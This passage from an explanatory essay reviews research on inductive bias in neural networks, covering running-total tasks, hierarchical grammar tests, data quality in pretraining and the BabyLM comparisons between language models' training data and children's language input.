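Transformers fall behind LSTMs when a task depends on keeping a running total. In *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models*, Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues (2026) trained networks to read a string of numbers and, after each one, give the remainder when the total so far is divided by a fixed number. When that fixed number is 2, the task is parity. An LSTM updates its summary of the string with every token, so a single rule for one step works for strings of any length. They call the preference for such a rule an "induction bias", after the induction step in a mathematical proof. A transformer can look back at the whole string each time, so nothing in its design favours a reusable step.

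For each version of the task, the team searched for the smallest training set from which at least one of 15 runs learned it, which took more than 200,000 training runs in all. The test strings had the same range of lengths as the training strings, so the networks did not have to handle anything out-of-distribution. For parity, the number of training strings they needed was:

| Longest string | 5 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
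|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 27 | 313 | 2,000 | 11,700 |
| LSTM | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Exchange rate | 7 | 78 | 1,000 | 5,850 |

The LSTM needed fewer training strings when the strings were longer, because a longer string contains more steps to learn from. The gap between the networks was even wider when there were more possible totals. When they had to track the remainder after division by 5, the LSTM needed 153 strings for lengths up to 5 and 80 for lengths up to 20. The transformer needed 671 and 2 million, so the ratio between the two rose from about 4 to 25,000. For lengths up to 30, the transformer did not learn the task even from the largest training set in the study.

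The task format makes a big difference, though. In another version, the network read the whole string before writing out the running totals. A transformer can look back at the total it has just written, and it needed 1,700 strings in this version instead of 2 million. That is still about 21 times what the LSTM needed in its better format. LSTMs did worse in this version because they have to remember the whole string before they start writing. For parity on strings of up to 10 digits, LSTMs needed 692 examples and transformers needed 198. An exchange rate therefore depends on both the design and the task format, and changing the format can reverse it.

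Ebrahimi and colleagues also compared learning all lengths together with learning each one separately. Even in the written-out format, which suited transformers best, one transformer learning lengths 2 to 10 together needed about 3.6 times as many examples as nine transformers learning one length each needed in total. Examples of one length apparently did not help it with the others. LSTMs gained a lot from mixed lengths in the formats that suited them.

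These tasks are artificial, and the team acknowledges that they leave out much of the complexity of real problems. Still, following a chess game or tracking a variable's value in a program also requires updating a state one step at a time.

### The Bitter Lesson and a refinement

*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) gives a general reason to expect overtaking. Looking back over 70 years of AI research, Sutton saw researchers repeatedly build their own knowledge into their systems. This helped at first, but then progress levelled off, and eventually a method that used far more computation for search or learning did better. For example, the program that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. Sutton tells similar stories about Go, speech recognition and computer vision. He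 thinks the pattern recurs because computation keeps getting cheaper, while researchers mostly work as if the amount available to them were fixed.

The results for images fit this account well. Sutton wrote in a March 2019 essay that modern vision networks had discarded everything except convolution and certain invariances, and the Vision Transformer dropped convolution in October 2020. The models that used convolutions on text fit it too. But Sutton's essay is about computation and mentions large training sets only in passing, so it doesn't directly support the claim that data replace assumptions.

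A model with fewer built-in assumptions can also do worse. An MLP assumes less about images than a Vision Transformer does. Both were trained on ImageNet-21k, a collection of about 14 million images that Bachmann and colleagues trimmed to 12 million. A Vision Transformer then scored 85.3% on ImageNet and the MLP 43.3%. The Vision Transformer was larger and took higher-resolution images, which must explain part of the difference but probably not all of it. This result is compatible with Sutton's advice to build in general methods for finding structure, since attention is arguably one of them.

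Hill generalizes from his argument about short links that designers don't need to build in a pattern an expert can find by studying the data, because a model can find it too. He says they should build in whatever helps with scale, learning or search. He thinks attention helps because computers can run it in parallel and because it lets a network search over many possible meanings of a sentence at once. In "Fruit flies like a banana", for instance, the network has to find the right senses of both "flies" and "like".

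Hill's rule explains why LSTMs lost their advantage on text, and why the Vision Transformer could learn the layout of a picture by itself. It explains the results on running totals less well. Every number in every training string is an example of how the total works, and a person would spot the pattern quickly, yet the transformer needed up to 2 million strings. MLPs had a similar difficulty with pictures. Any large collection of photographs shows that objects can appear anywhere in the frame. But after training on 12 million images, an MLP still gained about 8 points on ImageNet when Bachmann and colleagues averaged its answers over 100 random crops of each test picture. They took this as a sign that MLPs struggle to locate the object.

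How easily a network can represent a pattern therefore matters, as well as how often the pattern occurs. Hill's rule also needs enough data. The developer of the ARC transformer thinks that designing inductive biases into a model is bad practice, but much of the model's score depended on them in the ablations.

### Better text against better models

Developers can also put their knowledge into the choice of text. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tried to measure how much this has contributed. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published recipe for building and training a model, from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, and a public collection of text from the same year. They trained models on combinations of the two. They could not compare losses because the models had trained on different text, so they scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice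 questions.

At a budget of 10^19 arithmetic operations, the newer text cut the computing power needed to reach the same score by a factor of 12.0, and the newer recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. The two effects were mostly independent, and adding them together accounted for 88% of the variation in scores.

The 12-fold gain comes from the quality of the text rather than the amount. A fixed computing budget limits how many tokens a model can train on, however large the collection is. If Patel and Han had split their largest budget in the ratio that Chinchilla used, they would have trained a model of about 290 million parameters on 5.8 billion tokens. Even the 2019 collection, made up of web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, had about 9 billion. By 2025, the way of choosing pages had changed. For example, the builders of some newer collections train a classifier to predict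 which text will improve a model's performance. Choosing text that way might also favour pages that resemble benchmark questions, which would raise the measured gain.

Patel and Han's figure of 3.7 for recipes covers only refinements to the transformer, because their oldest recipe, GPT-2, already was one. It is therefore lower than Gundlach and colleagues' estimates for the switch from LSTMs, but close to the 2.6 they found for refinements that don't depend on scale. The two groups disagree more about text. Gundlach and colleagues reviewed earlier work and put the gain from better collections at no more than about 3 times, although they considered that estimate highly uncertain and thought newer collections could have a larger effect.

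Patel and Han warn that their result may not hold for larger models. A small model has little capacity, so the quality of its training data matters a great deal. A large one may do better with a bigger dataset of lower average quality, especially since strict filtering leaves less text and the model has to train on it many times. They also think better recipes mattered mainly because they made very large training runs possible, which a small experiment can't show. GPT-3 used about 31,000 times as much computation as their largest runs.

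## How training data can supply the missing assumptions

Averaging away variance makes a learner more reliable on cases like those it trained on. It doesn't explain how a model handles a new task from only a few examples, which many different rules could fit. For a model to do that, its training text would have to replace built-in assumptions in a second way, by teaching it biases that it then applies to the new task.

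Suppose a task's examples fit two rules, A and B, equally well. For each example, an ideal learner multiplies the odds of A over B by the example's probability under A divided by its probability under B. Here that ratio is always 1, so even 100,000 examples leave the odds unchanged. If the odds start at 1 to 9 and the learner allows a 1% chance that any example is wrong, one example that fits only A would multiply the odds by 99, bringing them to 11 to 1. Without such an example, only something from before the task, such as the architecture or earlier training, can favour A.

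### One question, two rules

English question formation is a standard example of this kind in linguistics. Speakers turn "My walrus does move the dogs that do wait" into "Does my walrus move the dogs that do wait?", and two different rules produce that question. The linear rule moves the first auxiliary (a helping verb such as "does" or "don't") to the front, so it depends only on the order of the words. The hierarchical rule moves the main verb's auxiliary, so it depends on which words form a clause inside a larger phrase.

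The linear rule turns "My walrus who doesn't sing does move" into the ungrammatical "Doesn't my walrus who sing does move?", while the hierarchical rule gives "Does my walrus who doesn't sing move?" Noam Chomsky argued that people must be born with a preference for hierarchical rules, because all children learn the hierarchical rule even though they rarely hear sentences that show which rule is correct.

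Researchers have turned this into a test for neural networks. They train a network only on questions that fit both rules, then have it turn statements like the one about the singing walrus into questions. The first word of each question shows which auxiliary the network moved. A network that always follows the linear rule scores 0%, and one that always follows the hierarchical rule scores 100%.

### Networks trained from scratch

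McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2020), in *Does syntax need to grow on trees?*, ran this test on recurrent networks with no earlier training. The sentences came from a small artificial grammar with a 75-word vocabulary. The team trained each combination of three types of recurrent network and three versions of attention (one of them no attention) from 100 random starts.

LSTMs nearly always followed the linear rule, with median scores of 1% to 5%. GRUs, which many developers treated as interchangeable with LSTMs, ranged from 1% to 78% depending on the type of attention. The difference between the two seems to be partly because an LSTM's internal values aren't kept within fixed limits as a GRU's are, so it can more easily count words and so track their positions. Limiting the LSTM's values raised its score from 5% to 43%.

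One simple recurrent network design got ordinary questions exactly right in the median run, but its scores on sentences that distinguish the two rules varied from 17% to 90% across random initializations. More training sentences consistent with both rules would not favor either one.

McCoy and colleagues tried a second task, changing the tense of verbs. Only a network built around the correct grammatical tree of each sentence preferred the hierarchical rule on both tasks. They suggested that learning syntax as people do may require built-in syntactic structure, at least for a learner that has only text. Petty and Frank (2021) reported in *Transformers Generalize Linearly* that transformers trained from scratch also preferred the linear rule.

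### Knowing a feature and using it

These networks had been trained only on the test sentences. Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Which Features Matter*, studied transformers that were first trained on ordinary text. They pretrained versions of RoBERTa on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words, and compared them with the published RoBERTa, which was pretrained on about 30 billion.

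They then fine-tuned every model to sort sentences into two groups, using 20 ambiguous tasks. In one task, every sentence in the first group contained the word "the" and had a main verb ending in "-ing". Sentences in the second group had neither feature, so a model could sort them perfectly by grammar or by looking for "the". The test sentences had one feature without the other, and the team scored the answers from −1 (always the surface feature) to 1 (always the linguistic feature).

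The models with little pretraining could recognise the linguistic features, since they did well when fine-tuned on unambiguous tasks that needed only one feature. But when they could use either kind of feature, they sorted by the surface feature. Only the model pretrained on 30 billion words preferred the linguistic features with any regularity. On this account, most of the pretraining went into learning which features matter, after the model had already learned to detect them.

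Warstadt and colleagues also mixed a few sentences that settled which rule was right into the ambiguous training sets, at rates of 0.1%, 0.3% or 1%. Models with more pretraining generally needed fewer of these sentences to switch to the linguistic rule, as an ideal learner would if it had considered that rule more likely from the start. But the models trained on 1 billion and 30 billion words differed in more than the amount of text. The 30-billion-word model was the published RoBERTa, which was as large as any model in the comparison, and its text included news, web pages and stories as well as Wikipedia and books. The result shows that pretraining can create the preference, but the number of words needed is uncertain.

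### Simpler text and deeper networks

It depends heavily on the kind of text. Mueller and Linzen (2023), in *How to Plant Trees in LMs*, returned to the question test with transformers modelled on Google's T5. They pretrained each one on a different collection, fine-tuned it on 100,000 ambiguous examples, and measured how often it moved the main auxiliary:

| Pretraining text | Words | Main auxiliary moved |
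|---|---|---|
| Transcribed speech to children | 5 million | 73% |
| Web pages | 100 million | 67% |
| Web pages plus speech to children | 105 million | 60% |
| English Wikipedia | 100 million | 27% |
| Wikipedia plus speech to children | 105 million | 20% |

With Wikipedia text, the model needed 1 billion words to score well above 50%. So 5 million words of simple speech had about the same effect as roughly 20 times as much web text or 200 times as much Wikipedia text. These figures are rough because the team tested only a few dataset sizes. More text of the same kind didn't always help. A similar model had scored 46% after 10 million words of Wikipedia.

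Mueller and Linzen suspect that simple text helps because the same words recur in many contexts and because the structure of short sentences is easy to see. Mixing simple text into the larger collections did not help, so they suggest training a model on simple text first and the rest later, though they did not test this.

Depth mattered more than size. The model trained on speech to children scored 73% with eight layers in each half of the network, but 49% with two. Among larger published models, all pretrained on about 34 billion words of web text, accuracy rose roughly three to five times as steeply with added parameters when those came from extra layers as when they came from wider ones. This may be because a deep network can combine words into phrases, and phrases into larger phrases, one layer at a time, but the team did not test this explanation.

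The strength of a model's learned preference can also vary between constructions. When turning active sentences into passive ones, even the Wikipedia model in the table picked the right noun 98% of the time. All of this evidence is from English.

### What next-word prediction adds

Transformers can also learn the hierarchical rule without pretraining on natural text. In *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees*, Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2025) trained transformers from scratch on artificial sentences, as Petty and Frank had, but varied what the networks had to predict.

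Suppose a network is trained on statements, each followed by the matching question. Under the language-modelling objective, which GPT-3 also used, it has to predict every token after the first, so it must model the statement as well as the question. Under the objective that Petty and Frank and others had used, it reads the statement and predicts only the question. Ahuja and colleagues compared these two objectives and three others on five grammatical tasks, with five random starts each.

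Nearly every network got the ordinary test sentences right. On the deciding sentences, only those trained to predict every next word did well across all five tasks. They averaged about 76% on English questions, with some runs reaching 100%, and close to 100% on German questions. The team then varied the depth, width and number of attention heads in networks trained on the other objectives, and the best of these averaged 60% on English questions.

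An earlier study by Murty and others found that transformers get ordinary questions right long before they begin to follow the hierarchical rule. Ahuja and colleagues took a network that had trained for 15,000 of its 300,000 steps and scored only 30% on the deciding sentences. They switched off selected attention heads without changing any weights. Switching off one set of heads raised the score to 100%, and switching off another lowered it to 0% while the network still got every ordinary question right. The same procedure failed on untrained networks, so it wasn't creating the rules itself.

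The same network therefore contained both rules, and the linear one remained after the network as a whole had moved towards the hierarchical one. The linear rule disappeared only when the team added training sentences that contradicted it. Warstadt and colleagues' results are consistent with this, since their models could also detect features that they did not yet rely on.

### Why the hierarchical rule can be simpler

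Ahuja and colleagues explain the preference by applying the same kind of odds to whole grammars. They used a simpler task, choosing the verb in sentences like "my zebra by the yaks swims". The verb agrees with the subject, "zebra", under the hierarchical rule and with the nearest noun, "yaks", under the linear rule. The training sentences again fitted both rules.

The team wrote four grammars that could have produced the sentences. The hierarchical grammar builds them out of nested phrases. The linear grammar builds them word by word, from left to right. A third simply lists every sentence pattern, and a fourth lets any type of word follow any other. Bayesian inference scores each grammar by adding the logarithm of its prior probability, which is higher for shorter grammars, to the logarithm of the probability it gives to the data. Scores closer to zero are better:

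| Grammar | Simplicity, 120 patterns | Fit | Total | Simplicity, 12 patterns | Fit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | −367 | −639 | **−1,006** | −169 | −34 | −203 |
| Linear | −619 | −616 | −1,235 | −190 | −30 | −220 |
| List of patterns | −4,567 | −574 | −5,141 | −281 | −30 | −311 |
| Any order | −58 | −2,297 | −2,355 | −51 | −121 | **−172** |

With 120 patterns, the hierarchical grammar does best. It can define a noun phrase once and reuse it wherever one occurs, so it needs 38 rules, while the linear grammar needs separate rules for different places and has 63. With only 12 patterns there is little to reuse, and the crudest grammar does best.

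Accordingly, the transformers trained on the varied sentences chose the hierarchically correct verb nearly every time, while those trained on the 12 patterns did so about half the time, which means they had no preference. Both training sets contained 50,000 sentences, so the variety made the difference. Anyone claiming that data replace assumptions therefore has to describe the data, because the number of tokens alone doesn't determine which preference a model acquires.

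This explanation rests only on a correlation in one artificial task, and Ahuja and colleagues don't claim that the networks contain these grammars. The scores also depend on how well the grammars are written. When an automatic search shortened them, the hierarchical grammar's lead on the varied sentences fell from 229 to 67. On the 12 patterns, the shortened hierarchical grammar scored best, but it no longer enforced the hierarchical rule.

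### Preferences from unrelated material

A model can learn a bias from data that does not resemble the later task. In *Injecting structural hints*, Papadimitriou and Jurafsky (2023) pretrained networks the size of the smallest GPT-2 on a billion tokens of artificial symbols, then trained them on Wikipedia text in English, Japanese or Basque. The symbols were unrelated to any words, so only structure could carry over.

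In one artificial language, every opening bracket had a matching closing bracket and the pairs nested, like clauses within clauses. In another, the pairs could cross. Two simpler languages, used for comparison, consisted of random symbols and of runs of ten symbols that were each repeated. The networks that had trained on crossing brackets predicted all three human languages best, followed by those trained on nested brackets, repetition and random symbols. Adding 1% of crossing pairs to the nested language also helped significantly. These networks benefited more from practice at linking symbols with few restrictions on where the partner could be than from nesting, which linguists have often considered the crucial assumption for learning language.

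In *What do Large Language Models Learn beyond Language?*, Madasu and Srivastava (2022) tested whether pretraining does more than reduce variance by keeping a large network from overfitting a small task. They used 19 tasks that have little to do with language, such as spotting palindromes and finding the median of a list, and trained networks on 10 to 10,000 examples, with and without pretraining on text. The networks without pretraining completely failed to learn palindromes and anagrams, even from 10,000 examples.

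Overfitting, or something like it, explains only part of the gap between pretrained networks and those trained without pretraining. Madasu and Srivastava shrank the original 110-million-parameter design in steps down to 4 million. Without pretraining, the middle sizes did better than the largest, but the best of them remained far behind the pretrained network. Shuffling the words of the pretraining text lowered one pretrained model's best performance by only about 2%, so what that model gained from pretraining was not mainly knowledge of word order. On some easy tasks with few examples, the networks without pretraining did better than the pretrained ones.

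### Learning from the prompt

In-context learning, in which the weights stay fixed, depends even more on the assumptions a model already has. Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights*, studied how a transformer generalises from a prompt. Suppose the prompt labels a red circle and a red square "dax" and a blue square "fep", and the model must label a blue circle. Colour alone explains all three labels, so a learner that looks for the simplest rule will answer "fep". A learner that compares the blue circle with each example will give each answer half the time, because the blue circle is as similar to the red circle as to the blue square.

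Small transformers trained on artificial objects followed the rule every time when they learned the examples through training, but relied entirely on similarity when the examples were in the prompt. In a further experiment, a network trained on prompts that could be solved only by a rule also applied rules to new prompts, so its way of using a prompt was a learned bias.

Chan and colleagues then gave a version of the puzzle, written in words, to language models pretrained on web text. A model with 1 billion parameters went by similarity, like the small transformers. One with 7 billion relied more on the rule, and one with 70 billion more still, though not completely. The team hypothesized that language is full of rules that depend on a few features, and that only large models pick this up and apply it to prompts. They couldn't test this directly because they would have had to retrain the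 large models on altered text. Making the small transformers bigger did not make them follow rules, so size alone is not enough.

This account would fit the GPT-3 team's suggestion that larger models are better at learning from a prompt. It would also fit the view of Griffiths and colleagues, who argue that the need for trillions of words is evidence that language models start without human-like inductive biases, and that pretraining can then give them strong ones. If a pretrained network is in effect a different learner, the question test's results for networks that were not pretrained are weak evidence about GPT-3's inductive biases, even though those networks failed it.

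Griffiths and colleagues regard in-context learning as a form of meta-learning, which means training on many tasks to get better at learning new ones. Predicting the next word in varied documents gives a model this kind of training as a side effect. However, some of their best evidence comes from networks trained on collections of tasks designed to teach a particular preference, and ordinary text may not teach the same thing.

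### Recall without generalisation

Two 2026 studies found cases in which models stored their training data well but generalised from them poorly. In *Latent Taxonomies*, Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues (2026) studied an inference that people make easily. Most people who are told that robins have a certain bone expect sparrows to have it too, but are less sure about whales.

The team invented eight creatures with made-up names and arranged them in a family tree, but never stated the tree in words. Each creature had six properties. Creatures in the same smallest group shared all six, and distant ones shared only two. The team continued pretraining existing language models for 5,000 steps, with sentences about these properties in 4 of the 32 passages in each batch. One creature also had a property that its closest relative was never given. The team measured how much more probability the models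 gave to the relative having this property than to it having properties of creatures in other groups.

The models extended the property to the close relative. When the team removed the shared properties, so that nothing in the text grouped the creatures, the effect vanished. The more ordinary pretraining models had before seeing the invented facts, the more strongly they generalised, as one would expect if pretraining supplies useful preferences.

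Larger models, however, generalised less. The models ranged from 70 million to 7 billion parameters, all received the same invented facts, and the pattern held within both families. The team attributes this to large models' ability to store each fact separately and quickly, which leaves less need to use the groups. Its measurements on one family support this, since the larger models memorised the facts faster and generalised from them more slowly.

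In Chan and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, larger models generalised better. The examples were in the prompt, so the models could apply habits from their whole pretraining. Sobotka and colleagues' facts had to be stored in the weights, and a bigger model has more room to store each one separately. They also note that developers usually increase data along with model size, and that large models might use the groups after seeing more examples. Because the training budget was fixed, their result shows a risk of increasing size without data, and it doesn't contradict the claim that data can supply assumptions. However, when the team stopped adding the invented facts, the models lost both the facts and the groupings within a few hundred steps. This is a bigger problem for the claim, because it suggests that a learned bias can fade if later text doesn't support it.

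Cacioli (2026), in *Exemplar Retrieval Without Overhypothesis Induction*, reports a more complete failure. Children learn that balls are round, and also the more general rule that object names tend to go with shapes. To test whether transformers learn such a rule, Cacioli trained small ones (3.4 to 25.6 million parameters) on sentences like "A blicket is a mundi zeppo frell thing". Each made-up noun always appeared with the same shape word, while its colour and texture words varied. Over 120 runs, the models picked the right shape for familiar nouns 100% of the time. For new nouns, they were right 50% to 52% of the time in the standard version of the text, where guessing gives 50%.

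That headline comparison proves little. The models had to choose between two shape words for a new noun without any example of it, so even a child who knew the general rule perfectly would have had to guess. In a more informative follow-up test, Cacioli put one sentence about a new noun in the prompt and then asked about the same noun. The correct shape word's average rank improved from 5.65 to 4.28, but it improved almost as much, to 4.33, when the question was about a different new noun. The models had apparently just become more likely to repeat a word from the prompt.

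Even this test is flawed, because the models had never trained on the new nouns. Their internal representations of those nouns were almost identical, so they could hardly have told them apart. The training text also used only a handful of sentence templates, which Cacioli acknowledges may have encouraged the models to rely on the template. Ahuja and colleagues' transformers likewise showed no preference for the hierarchical rule after training on only 12 sentence patterns. By contrast, Sobotka and colleagues' models did extend properties to related creatures, but they had already trained on a large amount of ordinary text, and their tokenisers split the invented names into two or three existing tokens.

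## What the gap between GPT-3's data and a child's shows

A child learns to talk from far less language than GPT-3 trained on. Griffiths and colleagues, among others, take this as evidence that transformers start without the assumptions people bring to language. If they are right, GPT-3 shows that a very large amount of extra data can make up for those missing assumptions, and the gap is a rough measure of how much is needed for language as a whole.

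### Counting the words

In *How Can We Accelerate Progress Towards Human-like Linguistic Generalization?*, Linzen (2020) collected estimates of how much language children encounter. Recordings from the home of an MIT professor show that one child heard or produced about 8 million words between the ages of 9 and 24 months, or 6.4 million a year. Children in poorer Western families hear about 3 million a year. Tsimane adults in Bolivia spend about one-fifteenth as much time per hour talking to their children as highly educated American families do, and those children also learn their language.

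Linzen estimated that people encounter fewer than 100 million words before adulthood, and he used 50 million for his main comparison. The text used to train Google's T5 had about 130 billion words, 2,600 times the 50 million. It was also about 40 times the 3.3 billion words used a year earlier to train Google's BERT.

GPT-3 trained on 300 billion tokens. An English token averages about three quarters of a word, which makes roughly 225 billion words. The size of the gap then depends on the human side of the comparison, where estimates vary a lot:

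- Wilkins (2026), in *Even Babies Are Still Way Better at Learning Than AI Models*, reports an interview that Michael Frank, a cognitive scientist at Stanford, gave to *MIT Technology Review* in August 2026. Frank said that toddlers start producing sentences after about 10 to 30 million words.
- Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge*, estimate 24 to 84 million words by age 12, including speech that the child overhears.
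- The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, assumes that a person hears and reads 2,000 words an hour, which gives about 200 million tokens by adulthood.

| Learner | Amount of language | GPT-3's text as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| Toddler starting to speak in sentences (Frank) | 10–30 million words | 7,500–22,500 |
| Child of 12 (Warstadt and colleagues) | 24–84 million words | 2,700–9,400 |
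| Person reaching adulthood (Linzen) | 50 million words | 4,500 |
| Person reaching adulthood (Patel) | 200 million tokens | 1,500 |

About a fifth of GPT-3's tokens were repeats, so counting only distinct text lowers every ratio of its data to a child's by a fifth. On any reasonable count, GPT-3 still had at least a thousand times as much data as a child. Patel says current models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, which is 50,000 to 500,000 times his estimate for a person, or more.

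### From the gap to missing assumptions

The argument from these figures to a conclusion about inductive bias has five steps:

1. GPT-3 trained on thousands of times as many words as a child meets.
2. It needed that many to reach its level of skill.
3. A child reaches at least the same level.
4. A learner that needs more data to reach the same level has assumptions that suit the problem less well.
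5. So a child starts with better assumptions about language than a transformer does.

Linzen wrote that massive transformers might work well only with far more text than people get, but that nobody knew whether this was so. He complained that the usual leaderboards could not settle the question because they did not account for how much text each model was trained on. T5, for example, scored 88.9% on SuperGLUE, more than 20 points above BERT, and the two models differed mainly in scale.

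Linzen's evidence that something was missing came from how the models generalised. After fine-tuning on a large set of examples, BERT was good at judging whether one sentence follows from another, but it was likely to conclude that "the detective followed the suspect" implies "the suspect followed the detective". Its sensitivity to word order varied widely with the random initial weights of the final layer and the order of the fine-tuning examples. Extra examples that showed why word order matters made it more consistent. He concluded that BERT had no strong inductive bias either way, whereas people would assume from the start that grammar matters.

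The third step is weak because GPT-3 and a child are good at different things. GPT-3 could answer more trivia questions than any ten-year-old, but it scored at chance on a test of whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences. An exchange rate requires the two to be at the same level, and no single test shows that they are.

The fourth step leaves out computation. A learner can also learn from less data by doing more computation on each example, for instance by going over it many times, and this doesn't require better assumptions about language.

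### Whether a model needs that much text

Developers train on enormous amounts of text partly because it has been easy to get. As long as computing power is the limit, a new token usually helps at least as much as a repeated one, so they have little reason to use less text. The amount GPT-3 used is therefore weak evidence of the amount it needed. A better test is to see how well anyone can train a model on a small, fixed amount of text.

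Linzen proposed leaderboards of this kind in 2020, including some for models trained on less than 100 million words. He later helped organise the BabyLM Challenge, a yearly competition that began in 2023. Entrants train a model on at most 100 million words in the "strict" track or 10 million in the "strict-small" track. The organisers supplied the text in the first round. About 56% of it was transcribed or scripted speech, and about 40% came from sources written for children or suitable for them.

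The first round drew 162 models from 31 teams. The organisers scored them on three main kinds of test. BLiMP presents pairs of sentences and checks whether the model gives the grammatical one a higher probability. GLUE is a mixture of language tasks such as spotting paraphrases. MSGS is the sorting test from the previous section, which scores a model from −1 (always the surface feature) to 1 (always grammar). For comparison, the organisers also tested RoBERTa and Meta's Llama 2, which had trained on far more text:

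| Model | Training text | BLiMP | GLUE | MSGS | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELC-BERT, winner of the strict track | 100 million words | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.47 | 0.74 |
| ELC-BERT, winner of the strict-small track | 10 million words | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.29 | 0.66 |
| Best of the organisers' own models | 100 million words | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.13 | 0.60 |
| RoBERTa | about 30 billion words | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.24 | 0.70 |
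| Llama 2 | 2 trillion tokens | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.26 | 0.71 |

A BabyLM model trained on roughly one fifteen-thousandth as much text as Llama 2 scored higher overall and came within about 3% of human performance on BLiMP. The comparison favours the small model. Llama 2 did the GLUE tasks from examples in the prompt, while the BabyLM entries were fine-tuned. The organisers also dropped test items containing words that appeared fewer than twice in the 10-million-word collection. Even so, Llama 2 did better on GLUE, and the two scored about the same on BLiMP.

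ELC-BERT owed its overall lead mostly to MSGS. In the 2020 study that introduced this test, only the RoBERTa pretrained on 30 billion words regularly preferred grammar, but ELC-BERT showed a stronger preference after training on 100 million words. This undermines the idea that a transformer needs billions of words of non-repeated text before it starts to favour grammar.

ELC-BERT reached its result by processing the same text more than 450 times. Counting repeats, it processed about 45 billion words, a fifth of GPT-3's total. The strict-small version made more than 2,000 passes through its text. People may replay some experiences in memory, but no child hears every sentence hundreds of times. Wilcox and colleagues (2025) therefore conclude that models can learn robust linguistic generalisations from a human-sized dataset, but not yet in a cognitively plausible way.

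### What won the BabyLM Challenge

Neither of the two systems that won a track in 2023 had rules of grammar built in. ELC-BERT combined several general refinements of the transformer, such as extra normalisation and attention that handles a word's position separately from its content. It also let each layer draw on a weighted mixture of all earlier layers. The other winner, Contextualizer, made extra training samples by recombining chunks of its training text.

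The most popular approach was curriculum learning, in which a model trains on its text in a chosen order, usually from easy to hard. Thirteen teams tried a version of it, and most saw no consistent improvement. A few teams tried to build in linguistic structure, for instance with a design that encourages tree-shaped representations of sentences, and none of them won.

In the second round, in 2024, models that used more computing power tended to score higher. The organisers thought this was unfair to teams with small budgets and unlike how children learn, so in 2025 they capped total exposure, counting repeats, at a billion words in the strict track and 100 million in the strict-small track. Either cap allows about ten passes through a full-sized collection.

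*Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that new architectures and training objectives again did best, and that computing power no longer predicted scores in the two strict tracks. But progress was modest. In the strict track, the best new entry averaged 58.4 on the language tasks, below the 63.0 that GPT-BERT, the previous year's winner, reached when the organisers retrained it under the new rules. In the strict-small track, the best entry scored 58.3 and GPT-BERT 57.3.

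The same results give a rough estimate of how much text better design can replace. The organisers also trained an ordinary GPT-2, which only learns to predict the next word. GPT-BERT also learns to fill in hidden words and includes refinements like ELC-BERT's. The best version of GPT-BERT scored 57.3 after training on 10 million words, while GPT-2 scored 55.4 after training on 100 million. On these tests, GPT-BERT's advantages more than made up for having a tenth of the text. Part of the difference may come from better tuning, since the organisers describe their GPT-2 as a naive baseline.

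The fourth round kept the same limits. Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues (2026), in *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, announced a new track for English, Dutch and Chinese. They also merged the separate tracks for images and interaction into the others. Leaderboard results from the summer of 2026 show that a change of design can help with grammar and do little for the average:

- *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) describes models with a modified attention step. One strict-small model scored 72.3 on BLiMP, where GPT-2 scored 65.2, and ranked eighth of 127 entries on that test. But the project's two strict-small models averaged 37.9 and 38.2 over all tasks, compared with 37.4 for GPT-2, and ranked 60th and 53rd.
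- *Looped GPT-BERT* (2026) reached 71.2 on BLiMP with only 12 million parameters, about a tenth of GPT-2's number. Its overall average was lower than GPT-2's, at 35.4.

### Grammar, facts and conversation

A child's language input mostly teaches the child to speak and understand, while GPT-3 also learned trivia, French, a little arithmetic and the plots of novels from its text. If most of its 225 billion words were needed for that kind of knowledge, the gap is weak evidence about how much text is needed to learn grammar. Zhang and others made this case in 2021, arguing that a model learns most of grammar from millions of words but needs billions for common-sense knowledge.

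The BabyLM scores fit this account. Models trained on 100 million words came close to human scores on BLiMP but did badly on EWoK, which tests basic knowledge of the world by asking which of two statements makes sense in a given situation. Guessing gives 50%. When *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* appeared in September 2026, its best model had the highest EWoK score in the strict track, 59.5%.

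Learning from a prompt, the ability that made GPT-3 famous, also seems to require training on billions of words, though these may include repeats. Charpentier and colleagues wanted to replace fine-tuning with examples in the prompt, but gave up because their models had too little data to learn reliably that way. They cite earlier work in which the attention patterns that support this ability appeared only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. A strict-track model processes at most a billion words, including repeats.

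But facts and prompting can't explain the whole gap, because the small models also do worse than children at things children learn from speech. A prize-winning 2025 paper tested whether models can detect when a speaker breaks ordinary norms of conversation, such as being relevant and truthful. Models trained on 100 million words did far worse than children. Producing language may be harder than judging it. On BLiMP, a model only has to choose between two finished sentences, whereas toddlers make up their own. Frank said in the interview that after 30 million words of training, GPT-2 is "a nonsense generator".

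### What else a child takes in

Children learn words while looking at things, handling them and getting answers from other people. In the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics' *Brains over Bots*, the researcher Caroline Rowland stresses that children seek out experiences and adapt their learning in response. If all that input counts, a child may even receive more data than GPT-3 did. Neuroscientists estimated in 2006 that a human retina sends the brain about 10 million bits a second. At that rate, one eye would deliver about 2 × 10^15 bits over the 200 million or so seconds that a child is awake before the age of 12. GPT-3's 300 billion tokens take up about 5 × 10^12 bits at 16 bits per token, some 400 times less.

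Linzen replied to this objection in 2020. He accepted that children learn from many sources but doubted that any plausible amount of non-linguistic input could make up for the difference between 50 million words and 130 billion. He wanted researchers to test the idea instead of using it as an excuse to ignore sample efficiency.

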